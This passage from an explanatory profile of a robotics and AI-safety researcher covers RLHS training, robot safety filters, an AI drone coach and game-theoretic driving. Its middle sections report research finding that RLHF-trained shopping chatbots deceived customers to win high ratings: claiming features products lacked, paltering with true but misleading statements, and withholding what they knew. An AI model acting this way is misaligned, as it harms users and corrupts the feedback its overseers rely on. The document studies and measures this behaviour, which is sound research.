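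Both methods estimate the customer's expected utility, but they average over different beliefs about the world. RLHF uses the evaluator's belief after the conversation, which the chatbot can change. RLHS uses the belief of a world model that doesn't take the conversation as input. What the chatbot says can still affect what the customer buys, as advice should, but it can't affect whether the product has 8K.

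The paper's theorem concerns how much hindsight is enough. Suppose the evaluator sees N steps of consequences and compares two outcomes. The theorem assumes that the reward at each step lies within a range of width R, that each later step counts for a fraction δ < 1 of the one before, and that the evaluator is noisily rational, like the people in SHARP's model. The evaluator then chooses with the same probabilities as someone who saw all the consequences, except that the difference in total reward may be off by up to

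δ^(N+1)·R / (1 − δ).

With R = 1 and δ = 0.9, the error can be up to 9 with no hindsight, about 3.1 after 10 steps and about 0.05 after 50. The result bounds only the error from stopping the simulation early and doesn't account for errors in the simulated consequences.

### How well hindsight worked

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot could see the features of three options, and the customer had to ask about those features. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if they bought something without the required feature. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. For example, paying $1,860 for an 8K television when another cost $1,438 gives a true utility of 0.77.

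A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, stood in for the human customers and evaluators during training. In a check on ten scenarios, its preferences matched those of the majority of human participants every time, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time.

In the shopping task, RLHF brought Llama-2-7B's average satisfaction rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. The average customer would have done better to buy nothing. With RLHS, the rating was lower, at 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18.

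In the human study, 200 participants shopped with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, trained with RLHF or RLHS. Straight after the conversation, they rated the two almost equally, 3.74 out of 5 for RLHF and 3.69 for RLHS. Once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the RLHF rating fell to 2.65, while the RLHS rating stayed at 3.71. True utility was −0.16 with RLHF and 0.43 with RLHS, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% and 23% respectively. A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. But the shoppers did not choose their own requirements, and the chatbot's replies were written in advance, so the study doesn't show how people would behave in longer conversations about things they need.

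The researchers also checked whether the effect spread beyond shopping. Models trained only on the shopping task took three public tests. On TruthfulQA, which uses questions that tend to draw out common falsehoods, RLHS beat RLHF. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognize made-up content, and TrustLLM covers several kinds of trustworthiness:

| Test of Llama-3-8B | Before this training | After RLHF | After RLHS |
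|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, average accuracy on hallucination tasks | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, answers shifted by the user's preferences (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| TrustLLM, refusals to reveal private data | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

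RLHS did best on every row, which is surprising for a model trained only on selling products. Several of its gains over the original model are small, though, and HaluEval uses yes-or-no questions, so scores near 0.5 are close to chance.

### What if the simulator is wrong?

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes are less dangerous than a customer's false hopes, because the chatbot can't cause the simulator's mistakes. It gains nothing by exaggerating if the exaggeration never reaches the simulator. To test how much simulated hindsight depends on the simulator's quality, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with Llama-2-7B, the same model they were training. Utility on the shopping task fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 that RLHF produced.

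This addresses the worry about persuasion well, but it doesn't prevent every kind of error. Suppose a simulator wrongly assumes that every television of a certain brand has 8K. The chatbot can't make that mistake worse, but training will still reward it for recommending that brand. The test was also easy, because the simulator only had to determine whether a product had a particular feature. Predicting the consequences of medical or financial advice is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences will need more adaptive simulations.

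Even an accurate simulation can leave out information the evaluator needs. In one of their failure cases, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with RLHS said only the $950 one did. The customer bought it, and it worked as promised. The hindsight covered only the purchased item, so the evaluator never learned about the cheaper one. Showing the evaluator every option would fix this in a simulated shop, but people rarely find out what would have happened had they chosen differently.

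### Measuring indifference to truth

RLHF could have caused the false 8K claim either by distorting the model's information about the products or by making the model stop reporting information it still had. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to distinguish the two. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined it as speech made without regard for whether it is true.

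Their Bullshit Index compares what a model tells the user with what it appears to believe. For each statement, p is the probability the model gives, in a separate multiple-choice question, that the statement is true, and y is 1 if the model tells the user the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. The index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between p and y.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts the first and third and denies the others, r is 0 and the index is 1. A model that always states the opposite of what it believes also has an index of 0, because its statements still depend on its beliefs, but its r is negative.

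After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285. When the chatbot had no information about a feature the customer wanted, the share of replies claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the chatbot had information showing that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's multiple-choice answers changed much less than its claims, which suggests that it mostly stopped reporting what it could still recognize. This interpretation depends on treating the multiple-choice probabilities as beliefs, a common but indirect method.

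RLHF also increased "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch this. In the shopping task, the loss of utility associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, more than for any other form of misleading language measured. Across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, RLHF increased the four forms of misleading language by about 8 to 10%, compared with 27 to 58% in the shopping task.

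Hu was also one of several hundred data contributors to *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of long professional tasks that Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) released in June. The best agent in their paper fully completed 24% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads a later Snorkel AI leaderboard with 38.2%.

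## The Johns Hopkins appointment and research agenda, 2025–2026

In August 2025, the month Hu defended his thesis, AIhub introduced him as an incoming assistant professor of computer science at Johns Hopkins University. An undated profile from Penn's xLAB also calls him incoming and lists him as a postdoctoral scholar there. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) lists him and two co-authors with the Johns Hopkins computer science department, and gives no other affiliation for him. This suggests that he has moved, but it doesn't confirm that he has started as a professor, because the paper gives no job titles or dates.

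His main awards are Human-Robot Interaction Pioneer (2024), Robotics: Science and Systems Pioneer (2025) and Cyber-Physical Systems Rising Star (2025).

### How safe is safe enough?

Hu told AIhub that this question is "almost unanswerable" when people might do anything. In his example of the fallen cyclist, 99.9% still means hitting one in a thousand. A car that always stops could reach that figure but would be useless in traffic.

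Testing also has limits. If a car gets through 3,000 independent encounters without a failure, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million encounters without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to people who behave like those in the test.

Hu concludes that statistical testing needs to be combined with guarantees that hold under a vetted set of conditions. He wants these guarantees to be as well established as those for bridges, power plants and elevators.

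The comparison is right about the form of the guarantee, since an elevator is certified as safe only up to a stated load. But an elevator can weigh its passengers and stay still if the load is too heavy, while a car can't make other drivers respect the limits in its ODD and may detect a violation too late to react.

Some limits on people are nearly as firm as a bridge's load limit, since tyre grip restricts how hard a car can brake and no pedestrian can run at 20 m/s. But a car that prepares for everything physically possible will often stop and wait. To do better, its designers have to assume something about what people will choose to do, as Deception Game does, and such an assumption is much harder to establish than the load on a bridge. Designers could at least use recorded traffic to measure how often people break a proposed limit. Hu doesn't say how rare such violations would have to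 be, or who should vet the conditions.

### Guaranteeing that the robot finishes

An ordinary safety filter only has to prevent failures, so it can succeed even if the robot never gets anywhere, as with the car that always stops. In *Winning a Won Game*, which Hu and Fernández Fisac jointly supervised, Oh and colleagues built a filter for a stronger requirement called "strict reach-avoid-stay". The robot must reach a target without failing on the way, then stay there safely for good.

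Suppose a car that can brake at 5 m/s² has to stop inside a bay 5 m long. If it enters at 10 m/s, it needs 10 m to stop and overshoots the bay. To stop inside, it must enter at about 7 m/s or less. A filter that only checks whether the car can reach the bay would accept the faster entry.

The new method avoids this by working backwards. It first computes the states inside the target from which the robot can safely stay there forever, despite any disturbance within stated bounds. It then computes the states from which the robot can reach that smaller set, treating any other entry into the target's interior as a failure. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s, it must therefore start braking at least 5 m before the bay. Oh and colleagues proved that the two results together give a valid control barrier function. As with the racing filter, reinforcement learning can approximate both results without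 equations for the robot's motion.

They tested it on a four-legged Unitree Go2 that had to cross a 25 cm gap. The robot's own controller only walked in the right direction. In simulation, a filter that only avoided failures left the hind legs on the starting side. Another that also aimed for the far side made the simulated robot jump but not land safely. With the new filter, the robot built up speed, crouched, jumped, landed and stayed upright, in simulation and on the real robot.

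The filter therefore supplied most of the skill and did much more than step in at the last moment. The proof also assumes exact values, but the robot used learned approximations. Hu's earlier neural filters had the same gap between theory and practice.

### Four topics for the new lab

Hu told AIhub that his Johns Hopkins lab would work on four topics. One of them, "uncertainty-aware interactive motion planning", continues his work on robots that act in order to learn. The robot could also learn by communicating or by using its sensors differently, and its planner has to decide which of these is worth the time. This is difficult because there are so many possible futures. Three drivers with two possible intentions each give 8 combinations, and if the intentions can change at each of five steps, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences.

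"Scalable and generalizable strategic decision-making" addresses a similar growth in computation for groups of robots, which must also coordinate in settings they were not designed for. For example, the traffic planner in *Blending Data-Driven Priors in Dynamic Games* (Lidard, Hu and colleagues, 2024) produced ten plans a second with about four vehicles. Its computation grows with the cube of the number of vehicles times the cube of the number of state variables. Each vehicle adds four state variables, so doubling the vehicles doubles both numbers and multiplies the computation by 2³ × 2³ = 64.

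"Human–AI co-evolution and co-adaptation" concerns AI that learns from people while helping them gain skill. The AI's model of a person goes out of date as the person improves, partly through the AI's own help. Hu traces his interest in this to *Future GPX Cyber Formula*, an anime he watched as a child, in which an AI co-pilot adapts to a racing driver and helps him improve.

"Safe human-compatible autonomy" concerns how a machine can keep a safety guarantee while respecting people's values and limited attention. A correct warning doesn't help if it comes too late for anyone to act on it.

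### An AI coach that steps back

Hu's work on co-adaptation has already produced an experiment. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained an AI to teach people to race drones. Hu was one of the paper's two supervising authors.

In this model, coaching is a game between a learner and an AI coach with different goals. The learner wants to fly the drone well now and is willing to rely on the AI. The coach is rewarded for how well the learner would fly without its help. If it shared the learner's goal, it would have an incentive to keep flying the drone itself.

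The coach mixes the learner's commands with those of an expert program. If the learner steers at 0.2 and the expert program would steer at 0.8, 50% assistance gives 0.5. The coach sets the percentage separately for roll and yaw, many times a second, based on the drone's situation and its estimate of the learner's skill. It gave novices more help, and its assistance varied sharply around the gates, where the next command matters most.

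Training on real people would have taken far too long, so Wang and colleagues used simulated learners. More skilled learners choose good actions more consistently, and each success or failure has some chance of changing a learner's skill. The researchers assumed that novices gain most from succeeding and that skilled learners gain more from their mistakes. That assumption already contains part of the case for stepping back as people improve, so the test with real people is important.

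In that test, 33 people flew in a simulator. Each flew two laps alone, 15 laps with one of three coaches (about 40 minutes), and then two more laps alone. One of the two comparison coaches reduced its help on a fixed schedule. The other made only the smallest corrections needed to keep the flight safe and complete the course, much like the racing filter Hu had worked on with Toyota. The table shows how each group changed from the first two solo laps to the last two. The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the true average change were zero.

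| Coach | Change in lap time | Change in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| New coach | −27.9% (p = 0.005) | −3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Fixed schedule | −11.3% (p = 0.21) | −2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Smallest corrections | −6.2% (p = 0.62) | −1.11 (p = 0.38) |

These results are promising, but they don't establish that the new coach is better than the others. When Wang and colleagues compared the groups directly, the p-values were between 0.09 and 0.16, so their claim of significant gains over the other coaches goes too far. With 11 people per group, only a very large difference would have been clear. No group practised without a coach, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone. The second test came straight after training, so it can't show whether the skill lasted.

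Wang and colleagues argue that the same principle should apply to coding agents, which currently have no incentive to account for what their users learn. They also connect over-reliance on AI with "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose influence as AI takes over more of what they do. Neither Hu's research statement nor his AIhub interview takes a position on wider AI risk or regulation.

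### Cues first, overrides last

Hu proposed a two-layer safety system for machines that share a task with a person. The outer layer guides the person away from danger with cues, such as a highlight on a screen, a vibration or a sound. The inner layer is a safety filter that takes physical control only if the cues fail.

His example is a person and a robot building something together. Stopping the robot halfway could leave an uneven surface or an unfinished structure, so the aim is to guarantee safety without ever having to stop the robot.

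The car from the stopping-distance example shows how the layers work together. At 10 m/s, the filter must brake at full force when the obstacle is 10 m away. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to a sound and then brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s². The car covers 15 m before the braking starts and 20 m during it, so the sound must play when the obstacle is 35 m away. The filter never acts if the driver responds as expected, but if the driver has done nothing after 2.5 seconds, the gap is down to 10 m and the filter brakes.

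This division of labour is sensible because, as in SHARP, a mistaken prediction about the driver doesn't weaken the guarantee. But the outer layer needs a good model of how people respond, and people may start to ignore cues that come too early or too often. Fixed rules triggered the drone coach's spoken and visual cues, and learning when to give a cue was still future work in 2026.

### Blending a learned policy with a game

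Hu also wants to combine large pre-trained models with game theory in robots. A model trained on recorded traffic drives much like people do, but it may handle an unusual interaction badly. A planner based on a dynamic game can compute how each driver's best action depends on what the others do, but only for the goals engineers have specified, and real drivers don't always act optimally.

KLGame, the method that Lidard, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines the two. Each driver in the game minimizes

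expected cost + λ·D(π‖π_ref),

where π gives the probability of each action, π_ref is the learned policy and λ sets how strongly the planner should stick to it. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)),

with the sum running over the actions a. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π favours actions that the learned policy considers unlikely. RLHF commonly uses the same penalty to keep a chatbot close to the model it started from.

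For a single decision with fixed costs, the best policy has a simple form:

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a)·exp(−cost(a)/λ).

Suppose the learned policy goes 80% of the time at a junction and yields 20%. Going carries a penalty of 2 for the risk of a collision, and yielding carries none. With λ = 1, going gets a weight of 0.8·e⁻² ≈ 0.108 and yielding keeps its weight of 0.2. Dividing each weight by their sum raises the probability of yielding to about 65%. With λ = 10, the penalty matters much less, and the car yields only about 23% of the time.

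The λ = 1 policy is a compromise between copying the learned policy and always yielding. Its expected cost and penalty add up to about 1.18, compared with 1.6 for copying the learned policy, all from the expected cost, and about 1.61 for always yielding, all from the penalty. The calculation is harder in a full game because the cost of going depends on what the other drivers do, and they are solving the same kind of problem.

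The formula also shows why blending alone can't guarantee safety. As long as λ is above zero and the costs are finite, the car will still sometimes go, however dangerous that is. And if the learned policy never yields, neither does the blended policy, because the weight on yielding is multiplied by zero.

In the racing experiments, Lidard and colleagues trained a reference policy on simulated races by two expert drivers, which overtook aggressively. With λ = 0, the car followed the racing line and never passed its rival, because its written goals did not reward overtaking. With λ = 50 it passed safely, and with λ = 50,000 it copied the experts so closely that it crashed.

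Over 100 varied races, the reference policy always overtook but stayed safe in only 73%. Blending raised the safe share to 85% and reduced overtaking to 96%. Letting the car also fall back on following the rival, with a collision check to decide when, raised the safe share to 95% and reduced overtaking to 92%.

KLGame also reduced collisions in ordinary traffic. In 500 difficult scenarios from Waymo's recordings, a car driven by the prediction network Motion Transformer had 60 collisions, while one driven by KLGame, guided by the same network, had 45. KLGame strayed slightly further from the recorded human paths, by an average of 2.45 m over eight seconds compared with 2.19 m. It still collided in 9% of scenarios, which is far too many even for a set chosen to be hard.

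Lidard and colleagues left open how to choose λ. They suggest estimating the value people prefer, which could reduce automation surprise when a person and an AI share control. But a driver's preferred setting may not be safe, so the car would still need a safety filter.
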